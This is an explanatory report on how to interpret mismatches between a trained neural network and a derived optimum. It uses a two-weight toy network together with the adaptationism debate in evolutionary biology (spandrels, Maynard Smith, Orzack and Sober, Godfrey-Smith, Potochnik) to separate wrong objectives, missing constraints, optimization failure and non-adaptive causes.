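# When a trained neural network does not match the derived optimum: how to interpret the mismatch

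## The derived optimum, the trained network and four ways they can differ

An optimality model of a neural network is a calculation of the best possible solution to the network's training task. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how, use these calculations to get something definite to look for in the trained network. Sometimes they find something else. The researcher may have misdescribed the objective or left out a limit on what the network can do, training may have ended too soon, or the unexpected feature may not affect performance. Evolutionary biologists face the same problem when an animal differs from the design they calculated for it, and much of the vocabulary for distinguishing the explanations comes from them.

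### Training, loss and seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. The standard tool for this is the stochastic gradient method. At each step, it uses a small batch of examples to compute which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, then moves each weight a little that way. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the Perceptron of 1957, an image classifier that corrected its coefficients after every mistake, as an early instance of the method. Theorists often study an idealized version of the method, gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth path.

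Training starts from the initialization, the values that the weights have before the first step, which are usually small random numbers. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, namely its initialization and the order in which the training examples arrive. Different seeds give different networks, but the differences are often small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the spread in final loss for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was about 0.0082 across runs that differed in both initialization and data order, 0.0076 when only the initialization differed and 0.0072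 when only the data order did. Each figure rests on five runs, which is too few to rank the two sources, but either one alone seems to produce most of the spread.

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains its most common form, in which training minimizes the sum of the loss and a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A coefficient, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. This sum is part of the effective objective, which is whatever training in fact favours. Finite data and any built-in preference for simple solutions are also part of it.

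### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model has a stated objective, a set of possible solutions and a set of constraints. This division is close to the one the biologist John Maynard Smith used for optimization models of evolution. A constraint limits which solutions the network can represent or what information it can use. The researcher uses these parts to work out the derived optimum, which may be one solution or a set of equally good ones. The trained solution is what the network computes after training and how it computes it. A mismatch is any measured difference between the derived optimum and the trained solution. A difference in training loss is called a loss gap, and a difference in internal mechanisms is called a structural gap.

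A network with two weights can show how this works. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. The task is to reproduce the input, so the target slope is 1. If the average of x² is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies the same pair of weights with an arbitrary target, because under suitable starting conditions a much larger linear network splits into independent pairs of this kind.

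The optimality model for this network has the loss as its objective, all pairs (a, b) as its possible solutions, and no constraints. The derived optimum is every pair with ab = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). Suppose a researcher trains the network and measures a slope of 0.9. The loss is then ½(0.1)² = 0.005 instead of the predicted zero.

There are four diagnoses to consider:

- The wrong objective: training minimized something other than the stated loss, and the network may be optimal by that other measure.
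- A missing constraint: the objective is right, but the network cannot represent the derived optimum or lacks the information for it.
- Optimization failure: a better solution exists within the constraints, and training did not reach it.
- A non-adaptive cause: the feature owes nothing to its effect on the objective. It may be left over from initialization, or be a by-product of something else.

The word "non-adaptive" comes from biology, where an adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce.

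Learning theory has near-counterparts for most of this list. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, splits a network's error into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent, and corresponds to a missing constraint. Statistical error comes from training on a finite sample instead of the full distribution, and covers one way of getting the objective wrong. Optimization error is the amount by which the algorithm's result falls short of the best result on that sample, and corresponds to optimization failure. The survey has no term for a non-adaptive cause, and it would be hard to add one because two networks with the same error can still differ internally.

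### Three causes of the same 0.9

Weight decay can produce the 0.9 by itself. Suppose it adds the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) with λ = 0.1. For any given product p = ab, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, where it is 0.1p. Training therefore minimizes ½(1 − p)² + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0.9. The total there is 0.095, compared with 0.1 at p = 1. In general, the optimum moves from 1 to 1 − λ. The mismatch arises because the researcher's stated objective omitted the penalty, not because of an algebra mistake or poor training.

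*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives the same shift for whole matrices. The penalty subtracts λ from the strength of every input-output relation in the data and eliminates those weaker than λ. This result requires two layers of weights that multiply each other. A single weight under the same penalty would settle at 1/1.1, or about 0.909. Attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words, contain such products of matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-3 and LLaMA reported a weight decay of 0.1. The omitted term in the toy example is therefore as strong as the one in some real models, although the size of its effect there depends on the data and the optimizer.

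A cap on the weights can also give 0.9. Suppose that neither weight can exceed 0.949, perhaps because the training program clips larger values after every step. The loss is then lowest when both weights are at the limit, where their product is 0.949 × 0.949, or about 0.9. The stated objective is correct in this case, but the cap keeps the loss from falling below 0.005, so further training would not reduce it.

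The remaining way to get 0.9 is to stop training too early. Without the penalty and the cap, gradient flow starting at a = b = 0.01 changes the product u = ab at the rate 2u(1 − u), as Saxe and colleagues show, so u follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The product starts at 0.0001 and is still only 0.005 at time 2, then reaches 0.23 by time 4, 0.5 at about 4.6 and 0.9 at 5.7. With a step size of 0.001, a researcher who got 0.9 stopped after 5,700 steps. At time 8, the product would have been 0.999. Growth is slow at first because the gradient vanishes at a = b = 0. That point is unstable, so almost any small displacement from it eventually grows, but a run that starts nearby takes a long time to leave.

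All three runs end with the same weights, a = b = 0.949, so the researcher cannot tell whether the cause was a penalty, a cap or an early stop by measuring the finished network's outputs, loss and weights, however precisely. The causes can also act together, and infinitely many combinations fit the same measurement. For example, a weight decay of 0.05 moves the optimum to 0.95, and a run from the same start reaches 0.9 on its way there if it stops at about time 6.3.

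### An uneven start and a gap with no loss

A non-adaptive cause shows up differently in this network. In this example, training starts at a = 2, b = 0 and runs to the end without the penalty or the cap. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² stays at its starting value of 4. The only positive weights that satisfy both ab = 1 and a² − b² = 4 are (2.06, 0.49), so training ends there. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the formula for any positive start. From a = b = 0.01, where a² − b² is zero, the same training ends at (1, 1).

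In both cases the slope is 1 and the loss is zero. Strictly speaking, (2.06, 0.49) belongs to the derived optimum, which contains every pair with a product of 1. The mismatch arises only for a researcher who predicted the balanced pair, perhaps because it has the smallest weights or looks the most natural. Every split gives the same loss and this one comes from the starting point, so that researcher would be mistaken to look for a reason why a strong first layer and a weak second layer serve the task better.

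Weight decay would change this conclusion. With λ = 0.1, the difference a² − b² shrinks exponentially, from 4 to less than 0.08 by time 20, and Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two weights must balance wherever training with weight decay converges. An uneven split in a network trained with weight decay would thus point to unfinished training. A balanced split is harder to interpret. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the paired attention matrices in the published weights of LLaMA 2 were mostly close to balance, as expected under weight decay. But if the matrices began at similar sizes, an approximate conservation law would also keep them close to balance.

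Conservation is exact only for gradient flow, but practical training takes finite, noisy steps. Nguyen and Montúfar tested how well conservation holds in practice by training a small six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 updates, using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. For many of the attention matrices, the quantities that should be constant in theory drifted less than comparable quantities that are not conserved, so the model kept some trace of its starting point. In two layers, though, this held for one type of matrix only during the first 5,000 updates, so that trace can fade with training.

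Features that make no difference to the training loss can still matter later. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that networks from different seeds differed in how well they generalized after fine-tuning, a further round of training on another task, even when their original training loss was matched. The experimenters also recombined the initializations and data orders of ten seeds into ninety new runs. A seed's original score barely predicted how its initialization performed with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how its data order performed with other initializations (0.02). This suggests that the two interact, so neither may be responsible on its own. However, each combination was run only once, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

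### Which change to the experiment separates the causes

A researcher cannot tell from the trained network alone whether a penalty, a cap or an early stop produced it, so they have to change the experiment and see how the slope ab responds. The table gives ab after each change, with everything else held fixed.

| Cause | Finished network | Train longer | Remove weight decay | Raise the cap above 1 | Restart from other positive weights |
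|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | (0.949, 0.949), slope 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cap of 0.949 | (0.949, 0.949), slope 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stop at time 5.7 | (0.949, 0.949), slope 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | varies |
| Uneven start at (2, 0) | (2.06, 0.49), slope 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, with a new split |

Longer training raises the slope only in the run that stopped early. Removing the penalty raises it only where a penalty was applied, and lifting the cap raises it only where the cap was binding. To test for the uneven split, the researcher can change the starting point. Training from (0, 2) instead of (2, 0) ends at (0.49, 2.06). A new starting point also affects the run that stopped early, because it changes how far training gets in the time available. From a = b = 0.1, the slope is already 0.999 at time 5.7. The researcher should therefore compare starting points only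 after training has converged.

Each change needs to be made separately, because turning off weight decay and extending the run together will bring the slope to 1 whether the penalty or the early stop caused the mismatch. Partial changes are often more informative than removal, because the theory predicts how far the slope should move as well as in which direction. Halving λ to 0.05 should bring a converged network's slope to 0.95. Raising the cap to 0.97 should bring it to 0.94.

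The table separates objectives from constraints too sharply, because weight decay can act as either. Developers of large language models mostly train with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight and applies weight decay as a separate shrinkage, outside the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if training uses all the data at every step and converges, then under mild conditions on the step sizes it ends at a candidate solution to the problem of minimizing the original loss with no weight larger than 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 this cap is 10, which leaves ab = 1 comfortably within reach. Under AdamW, this setting would therefore explain none of the mismatch, although it explained all of it when weight decay was a penalty added to the loss.

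Kobayashi and colleagues find instead that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW's resting points coincide with those of a penalized loss, though with a different effective strength. In their small transformers, the paired matrices moved towards balance at a speed that tracked the weight decay. Neither result establishes what happens in a large, noisy run that never converges. In the two-weight network, however, the two accounts give clearly different slopes. If λ is 0.5, an ordinary penalty of that strength would pull the slope down to 0.5, while a cap of 2 on each weight would leave it at 1.

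## Two uses of optimality models in biology

The experiments on the two-weight network separate the causes only if the researcher considers all of them. Someone convinced that training always finds the optimum would have no reason to try a different starting point. Evolutionary biologists have long accused one another of overlooking possible causes in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces their debate back to the nineteenth century. Adaptationism is the thesis that natural selection alone is enough to explain most traits and that these traits are locally optimal, meaning better than the alternatives open to the organism.

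Some biologists build optimality models to test whether a trait is optimal. In this test use, a failed prediction counts against the trait's optimality. In the heuristic use, biologists assume optimality for the sake of inquiry and take a failed prediction as a sign that they were wrong about the objective or the constraints. Two careful biologists can therefore draw different conclusions from the same mismatch.

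### The spandrels critique

The modern dispute usually starts with *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published in 1979. They objected that when evidence went against one adaptive explanation of a trait, biologists tended to propose another without asking whether the trait needed a different kind of explanation. A resourceful biologist can always think of another possible benefit, so under this practice no number of failed explanations would count against the assumption that the trait has a benefit.

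The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Anyone who rests a round dome on four arches creates these spaces. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (Gould, 1997) defined spandrels as necessary by-products of another design decision, rather than adaptations that are useful in themselves. A by-product can acquire a use later, as the spaces in the basilica did, so a biologist who finds a use for a trait has not yet explained why the trait exists.

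By-products were only one of the alternatives to adaptation in the 1979 paper. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik, 2008) lists several of the others. The few animals that start a new population may carry an unusual sample of genes. Chance can spread a slightly harmful variant through a population, or eliminate a useful one while it is still rare. Selection on one trait can also change another trait that is tied to it. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection matters, but as pluralists they held that several kinds of cause shape traits and that biologists should consider the others before or alongside adaptation.

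### Maynard Smith and the gannet

Maynard Smith had already answered a form of this charge in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). In his account, an optimality model contains hypotheses about the constraints (which traits are possible), the criterion (what selection maximizes) and heredity (how offspring resemble their parents). A biologist who tests the model is testing those hypotheses, not the general proposition that nature optimizes, which was assumed in building the model. If so, replacing a failed hypothesis with a new one is ordinary science, as long as the new one can also fail.

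His example of a failed prediction was the number of eggs laid by the gannet, a large seabird. A simple model takes the number of chicks raised per season as the objective, and predicts that a pair will lay as many eggs as it can raise chicks. A pair of gannets can raise two chicks but lays only one egg.

One possible repair is to change the criterion. Gannets breed in many seasons, so the number of chicks raised over a lifetime might be a better objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird raising one chick a year has a 95% chance of surviving to the next season. It will breed in 20 seasons on average and raise 20 chicks. If raising two chicks a year lowered its chance of survival to 88%, it would breed in only 8.3 seasons and raise about 17, so laying one egg would be the better policy. Raising two would be better only if survival stayed above 90%. A field study that found 94%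 survival among parents of two chicks would therefore rule out this repair, unless chicks raised in pairs had worse prospects of their own.

Other ways to repair the model leave the criterion unchanged. Food may have become more plentiful since the one-egg habit evolved, and selection may not have had time to adjust egg number. In a network, this report would call that an optimization failure. Alternatively, gannets may differ too little in the genes that affect egg number for selection to change it, in which case the hypothesis about heredity was wrong.

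Each of these hypotheses is testable, which answers the accusation that adaptive explanations are mere stories. It does not fully answer Gould and Lewontin, who objected to the practice of replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. If the survival study refutes the first repair, the biologist can propose another based on the weight of the chicks, then on predators, then on the weather. Every step may be good science even if the biologist never questions the shared assumption that the trait is optimal. Maynard Smith's third category does allow the biologist to trace the failure to heredity and conclude that the trait is not optimal, but the method includes no rule for when to do so.

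Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith kept to this position in a 1990 review. They held that optimization models test a biologist's insight into constraints and improve the understanding of adaptations, but are not meant to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless cites their review as an important example of the belief that selection governs everything that matters in the evolution of traits. The two descriptions are compatible, since a biologist can believe a proposition without trying to test it. Maynard Smith also conceded, in a passage quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001), that optimization methods cannot be useful unless organisms are in fact well adapted for survival and reproduction. The heuristic use of these models therefore depends on a moderate empirical claim that it does not test.

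### Orzack and Sober's test

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, rejected the idea that optimality models cannot test optimality. They regarded the optimality of a trait as a possible conclusion of an investigation, and never as its premise. To say what the conclusion would be, they distinguished three propositions about a trait T:

- U, for ubiquitous: natural selection played some role in the evolution of T.
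- I, for important: natural selection was an important cause of the evolution of T.
- O, for optimal: selection is enough by itself to explain how T evolved, and T is locally optimal.

O implies I, and I implies U, but neither converse holds. Orzack and Sober illustrate the difference between U and I with genetic drift, the random change in how common each version of a gene is in a finite population. Let N be the effective size of the population and s the small disadvantage of one version of a gene. If 2Ns is much less than 1, drift outweighs selection. With a disadvantage of 0.00001 in a population of 1,000, 2Ns is 0.02. Selection occurs, so U is true, but anyone predicting the average trait can ignore it, so I is false. With the same disadvantage in a population of one million, 2Ns is 20 and selection is important. When 2Ns is about 1, selection and drift both matter, so I is true but O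 is false, because selection alone does not explain the outcome.

Heredity can also separate I from O, even without drift. Suppose the best version of a trait appears only in animals that inherit two different versions of a gene. When two such animals mate, on average only half of their offspring have the same combination, so the best version cannot spread to the whole population, however strongly selection favours it.

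Orzack and Sober test whether O is true of a real trait by using a censored model, their term for one in which selection is the only evolutionary force. All optimality models are censored. An uncensored model adds other influences, such as drift, mutation, migration or the genetics of the trait. If the censored model's predictions fit the data to within statistical error, adding these influences could not improve them significantly, and it is reasonable to accept O. The fit has to be numerical and hold for individuals as well as for the population average. A model that gets only the direction of a trend right supports I at most.

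A censored model still contains some constraints. A model of how many sons and daughters a wasp should produce may assume that all the competing wasps lay the same number of eggs. Similarly, no one counts an elephant's inability to escape predators by flying as a failure to reach a local optimum. These background constraints are not always easy to distinguish from the ones that count against optimality, partly because, as Amundson observes, the two sides of the dispute mean different things by "constraint".

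Under this procedure, the chick-counting model would fail for the gannet. The biologist could then revise the criterion or the constraints, but would need independent grounds for the change, and the revised model would have to pass the same test. Until one did, the biologist would not be justified in calling the single egg optimal. Running out of ideas would not justify calling it suboptimal either, because Orzack and Sober require the same support for both claims. They also point out that non-adaptive stories are as easy to invent as adaptive ones, so if that ease made adaptationism untestable, it would make pluralism untestable too.

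One failure cannot refute adaptationism, because the thesis is about most traits, not all. Orzack and Sober exclude molecular traits, such as DNA and protein sequences, where many adaptationists already accept that selection may have had little influence. For other traits, they propose counting the successes and failures of many separate models. Forty or fifty properly designed studies might be enough, and they would consider adaptationism correct if 45 out of 50 showed a locally optimal trait. If the 50 traits were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of optimal traits would be about 78% to 97%.

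Biologists do not choose traits at random, however. Maynard Smith acknowledged that the traits chosen were mostly ones for which a neutral explanation was implausible. Godfrey-Smith does not object to this choice, but warns against generalizing from such traits to all of biology. There are also few results to count so far. Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that could distinguish I from O. In one, the nesting behaviour of digger wasps in New Hampshire matched the predicted optimum, but the same model failed for a population in Michigan. The other, on sex ratios in the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, supported I but not O.

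### Brandon and Rausher's objection

Brandon and Rausher's comment *Testing Adaptationism* (2017, first published in 1996) called both the statement of the thesis and the method of testing it seriously flawed. According to Godfrey-Smith, one of their criticisms is that the test favours adaptationism. If a selection-only model fits the data, Orzack and Sober's procedure counts this as a success for selection, even if a model containing only some other factor would have fitted just as well.

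The two-weight network shows how this can go wrong. A researcher who knows weight decay was on can derive an optimum of 0.9, measure 0.9 and declare the network optimal. But a model of slow growth from small weights also gives 0.9 if training stopped at the right moment, and a researcher who tested only the first model would miss this.

Their other criticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that claiming a trait is locally optimal is different from claiming that selection is important. They therefore think a test of how much selection matters should not use optimality models, which they regard as incompatible with universal features of how organisms work. The heterozygote case gives this criticism some support, because selection can be the only force acting there and still not produce the best trait throughout the population.

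Orzack and Sober published a response in the same issue of the *American Naturalist*. Their original paper already contained part of an answer to the charge of bias: they wrote that an optimality explanation has no precedence over its rivals, and that more data are needed when two explanations work equally well. Godfrey-Smith still sides with Brandon and Rausher on this point, because the main statement of the test does not include that condition. In the later version of the test described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Orzack co-wrote, the biologist accepts O only if the censored model succeeds where an uncensored one fails. This version is stricter, but an uncensored model usually has more adjustable quantities, so it will tend to fit the existing data better whether or not the added factors were real causes.

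Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing models of similar complexity instead. A biologist with room for three adjustable quantities could use them all to describe selection in detail, use them all to describe drift, or divide them between the two. Adaptationism would be right if the selection models did best in most cases. This removes the bias. It also suits the early-stop example, where the researcher would have to give both explanations the same chance to fit.

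Brandon and Rausher did not think the outcome mattered much for working biologists. They wrote that looking for adaptations might remain a valuable way to do research even if adaptationism turned out to be false or untestable.

### Three adaptationisms after a failed prediction

Godfrey-Smith explains how this is possible by splitting adaptationism into three positions, none of which implies another. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and constraints on variation so few, that biologists can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone. It is close to the thesis that Orzack and Sober want to test. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the central question of biology and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that the best way to study organisms is to look for adaptation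 and good design.

An empirical adaptationist who learns about the gannet's second chick will reject the model and build another. The usual justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that biologists never know enough about nature to be sure their model is correct. This is reasonable for a while, but even a biologist who starts with good reason to expect optimality should give up that expectation after enough failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of traits are optimal, that models of optimal traits fail half the time because biologists make mistakes, and that models of other traits fail 95% of the time. If each model is an independent attempt, the probability that the trait is optimal drops from 90% to 83% after one failure, 71% after two, 57% after three and 41% after four. In these terms, Gould and Lewontin complained that their colleagues behaved as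 if the probability never changed.

Explanatory adaptationists rank questions by importance, so their view doesn't imply any particular explanation of why the gannet lays one egg. Godfrey-Smith explains that, on this view, selection could account for only 1% of genetic change at the molecular level and still be the most important factor in evolution, provided that it explained eyes and wings. Motoo Kimura, who developed the neutral theory that most molecular variation comes from mutation and drift, disliked this ranking. He thought a true explanation was worth having whether or not it concerned adaptation.

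Methodological adaptationism allows the widest range of conclusions when an optimality model fails. Its followers start with the model because they find that productive, and they can end by deciding that selection had little influence on the trait. The size and direction of the deviation may suggest what to investigate next. The heuristic use of optimality models follows this policy, which its defenders justify mostly by its record. The biologist Ernst Mayr credited every advance in physiology to asking what an organ is for, which is surely too strong. Gould and Lewontin thought the policy encouraged bad habits, above all rescuing refuted hypotheses. Both the defenders and the critics could be right, because a policy can produce many good hypotheses and also make its users slow to abandon bad ones.

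### Strong and weak use

Potochnik argues that most biologists who build optimality models put them to a weak use, claiming only that the model correctly represents the part that selection played in shaping a trait. Philosophers want to test the strong use, in which the biologist claims that the model represents every important influence on the trait. Even a small error in the predictions counts against a model in its strong use, because either the biologist misdescribed selection or something else affected the trait. In the weak use, moderate errors are expected, because drift and constraints left out of the model can move the trait away from the prediction even if the account of selection is correct.

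The tolerance has limits. Potochnik gives a hypothetical case in which kangaroos, which travel by leaping, would do even better by running on two legs. A model that predicted running kangaroos would in some sense be right about the advantages. But the early stages of a change from leaping to running would leave the animals worse off, so running is very unlikely to evolve, and a biologist would learn little about kangaroos from a model that ignores this.

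Potochnik infers what biologists intend from how they test their models. They rarely check whether a trait sits exactly at the optimum, and mostly test the model's assumptions. In Parker's work on dung flies, for example, males wait for females at cowpats, and each male has to decide when to leave and look for another cowpat. Parker found that the waiting times followed an exponential distribution. He then measured how often females arrived at cowpats of different ages and how long a male took to find another cowpat. Given those measurements, the observed waiting times gave every male the same chance of reproducing. Because Parker checked the objective separately from the behaviour it was supposed to explain, the model is harder to dismiss as a story fitted to the data.

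A model can also be useful in its weak form when its prediction fails badly. When a female *Nasonia* lays eggs in a host that already contains another female's brood, an optimality model predicts that she will produce more sons the larger the first brood is, because her sons can mate with females other than their sisters. Orzack found in 1986 that wasps fitted this prediction poorly. He suggested that a female detects the earlier brood by a chemical trace and adjusts her sex ratio only roughly, and that a small brood leaves a trace too faint for her to notice. This proposed constraint on her information still needed confirmation, but he arrived at it by examining where the optimality model failed.

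The weak use differs from the heuristic use, although both can continue after a prediction fails. In the heuristic use, a biologist temporarily assumes that the trait is optimal and revises the model until it fits or the assumption becomes untenable. In the weak use, a biologist can leave the model as it is and attribute the remaining difference to drift. Potochnik also does not recommend looking for adaptations first, and thinks that the other influences deserve study in their own right. The drawback of the weak use is that its successes prove less. For Potochnik, they show only that selection played some role (proposition U), whereas Orzack and Sober would accept proposition I when a model gets the trend right.

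### How far the analogy with training carries

Most of this argument also applies to interpretability research. Loss corresponds to fitness, and the networks that an architecture can represent correspond to the possible traits. A researcher who keeps proposing new benefits for an unexplained feature of a network is open to the spandrels critique. But selection and gradient descent work differently, so the possible explanations for a failed prediction differ too.

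Selection acts on a population of competing individuals and works only if they differ. Godfrey-Smith notes that the power biologists attribute to selection belongs to variation and selection together, because a mutation's advantage, however large, does not make it more likely to arise. Gradient descent changes a single network and computes, for every weight, which direction would lower the loss. The hypothesis that gannets lack the variation to lay two eggs therefore has no close counterpart in a network. The nearest counterpart is a point where the gradient vanishes, such as a = b = 0 in the two-weight network, where training stalls even though better weights exist. However, as in the kangaroo example, gradient descent can miss a better solution that lies beyond a worse one, because it follows the local slope.

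Competition also allows explanations in biology that do not apply to separate training runs. Two behaviours can coexist in a population because each does better when it is rare. Networks trained separately from different seeds do not interact, so this kind of balance cannot explain why half of them solve a task one way and half another.

The learning rule corresponds to heredity in Maynard Smith's list. Heredity can keep the best trait from spreading, as in the heterozygote case, and a learning rule can keep a network from reaching a solution that its architecture allows. That is why the two-weight network that started at (2, 0) without weight decay did not end at the balanced pair (1, 1). The choice of rule can matter as much as the objective, because the same weight decay can act as a penalty under one rule and as a cap under another. Biologists often have to infer the genetics of a trait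 from breeding experiments. Researchers who train a network can read its learning rule in the code, but that does not tell them where a long training run will end.

They also know the loss, while biologists dispute whether selection maximizes anything. The biologist Grafen argues that, once the concepts are made precise, selection leads towards the optimization of fitness in a very strong sense, but he presents this as an answer to a continuing disagreement. By contrast, the loss provably never rises under gradient flow, because it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. This guarantee covers only the loss that gradient flow follows, including any penalty. It does not extend to the finite, noisy steps of practical training, or ensure that the loss reaches its minimum.

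The largest practical difference is that researchers can rerun training. Nobody can repeat the evolution of the gannet with the food supply held at its old level, so biologists compare related species that live in different conditions, or test a model's assumptions one at a time, as Parker did with the dung flies. A researcher with a small network can remove the weight decay and retrain it the same afternoon. An explanation for a mismatch that a biologist might be unable to test for years can therefore be tested in the next run. This advantage shrinks as networks grow, because a researcher who cannot afford to repeat a training run has only one network with one history, and is in much the same position as the biologist studying the gannet.

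## Establishing that the network differs from the optimum

Before retraining, a researcher should check that the network really differs from the derived optimum. If the predicted slope is 1 and the network's is 0.9, the difference may be no larger than the usual variation between seeds. It is also a mistake to call a network optimal just because it roughly follows the prediction.

### A tolerance set in advance

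Trained networks pass a qualitative test if the measurements go in the predicted direction, and a quantitative test if the measurements match the predicted values within a tolerance chosen beforehand. Suppose the derived slopes for two tasks are 1 and 2, and the trained networks reach 0.6 and 0.9. The networks pass the qualitative test because the slope rises from the first task to the second, as predicted, but they fail the quantitative test under any reasonable tolerance.

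In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober accept only a quantitative match as evidence of optimality, because a trait can move in the predicted direction and still stop short of the optimum. This argument is even stronger for neural networks, because gradient descent lowers the loss from a random start. Almost any trained network has therefore moved some way towards the optimum, which makes a match in direction nearly guaranteed.

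Without a tolerance set in advance, people can disagree about whether the same data fit a prediction. Orzack and Sober cite wasp sex ratios published in 1980, in which one pair of authors saw "incredible precision" and another author saw "a great deal of scatter". The researcher also has to choose the statistical test in advance, because tests can disagree. Most models of these sex ratios predict that a female laying eggs alone will produce only daughters, but in many species she nearly always produces some sons. A goodness-of-fit test divides by the expected number of sons, which is zero, so the measured misfit is infinite, even though the correlation between predicted and observed sex ratios could be high.

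Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model's assumptions are wrong. Millstein, in *Adaptationism and Optimality*, reviews a book of essays in which Herre, Machado and West discuss the sex ratios of fig wasps. The optimality model gets the direction right but seldom the numbers, and they argue that biologists can conclude little from this until they have tested the assumptions too. The two-weight network has a similar problem. With a weight decay of 0.1, the optimum is 0.9 only if the average of x² is 1. If the average is 0.5, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the loss, and the optimum is 0.8. In that case, a researcher who expected 0.9 and measured 0.8 would be wrong about the data, and the network would be at its optimum.

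Using too few seeds can also hide a mismatch. The language model described earlier had a standard deviation in final loss of about 0.0082 across five runs. The 95% confidence interval from those runs extends about 0.010 on either side of their average, so if a theorist had derived a minimum loss for the model, a true gap of 0.005 could easily go unnoticed. With the same spread but only two runs, the interval would extend about 0.074, and a much worse network could still appear to agree with the prediction. Orzack and Sober warn of a related bias: individuals look alike when a biologist has too few observations to tell them apart. One remedy is to require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance around the predicted value, rather than just to include that value. With a tolerance of 0.02, five runs could pass this test, but the interval from two runs would be too wide.

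### Every network has to fit

Orzack and Sober also require that individuals not differ significantly in how well they fit the prediction. Their example is the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs her own nest or enters one that another female has dug, and she makes this choice about twelve times in her six-week life. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins modeled the best mix of digging and entering, and the mix observed in a New Hampshire population was close to their prediction. A χ² test comparing the observed and predicted counts gave a value of 0.608 with one degree of freedom. If the model were correct, chance alone would produce a worse fit about 44% of the time.

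This result alone would not show that any wasp behaved optimally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best policy is to dig 60% of the time. If 60% of the wasps always dug and 40% always entered, the population would match the prediction on average, but no wasp would follow the policy. Brockmann and Dawkins therefore compared the lifetime records of individual wasps and found no significant differences in their mixes of digging and entering. Orzack and Sober concluded that nesting behaviour in this population was optimal. However, a wasp following the 60% policy could easily dig anywhere from four to ten times in twelve decisions, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences between wasps.

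Averaging over seeds can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains ten copies of the two-weight network, and five end with a slope of 0.8 and five with 1.2. The average slope is exactly 1, but no network has that slope. The average loss does show the mismatch, because each network has a loss of 0.02 instead of zero. No network can have a loss below a correctly derived minimum, so the average loss can equal the minimum only if every network reaches it. Averages of other features, such as attention patterns, can match the optimum even when no network does.

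An average across networks can also miss the optimum when every network reaches it. The two uneven starts described earlier led to weights of (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06), both with a slope of 1. Averaging them gives about 1.27 for each weight and a slope of 1.62. Homogeneity here means that every network fits the prediction, even if their weights differ. Similarly, two digger wasps may be following the same policy even if, at a given moment, one is digging while the other enters a nest.

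*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in transformers that process sequences of brackets. Most of the networks relied on specialized attention in layer 1, but one network trained from an additional seed reached comparable accuracy over long distances with specialized attention in layer 0 instead. Averaging the attention patterns of the two kinds of network would describe one with some specialization in both layers, which no seed produced.

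### Loss gaps and structural gaps

A researcher can measure the loss gap and the structural gap separately, and each combination suggests a different next step.

| | No structural gap | Structural gap |
|---|---|---|
| No loss gap | The network matches the prediction, although another explanation may predict the same values. | Several solutions are equally good. Initialization or a small unstated penalty may have decided between them. |
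| Loss gap | The network has the predicted mechanism but the wrong values. Suspect weight decay, a cap or an early stop. | All four diagnoses are open. A constraint may exclude the predicted mechanism, or training may have settled on a worse one. |

The balanced network with a slope of 0.9 belongs at the bottom left. If the researcher predicted balanced weights, the network that ended at (2.06, 0.49) belongs at the top right. The researcher has the least information when both gaps are present, and starting a run at the derived optimum can help.

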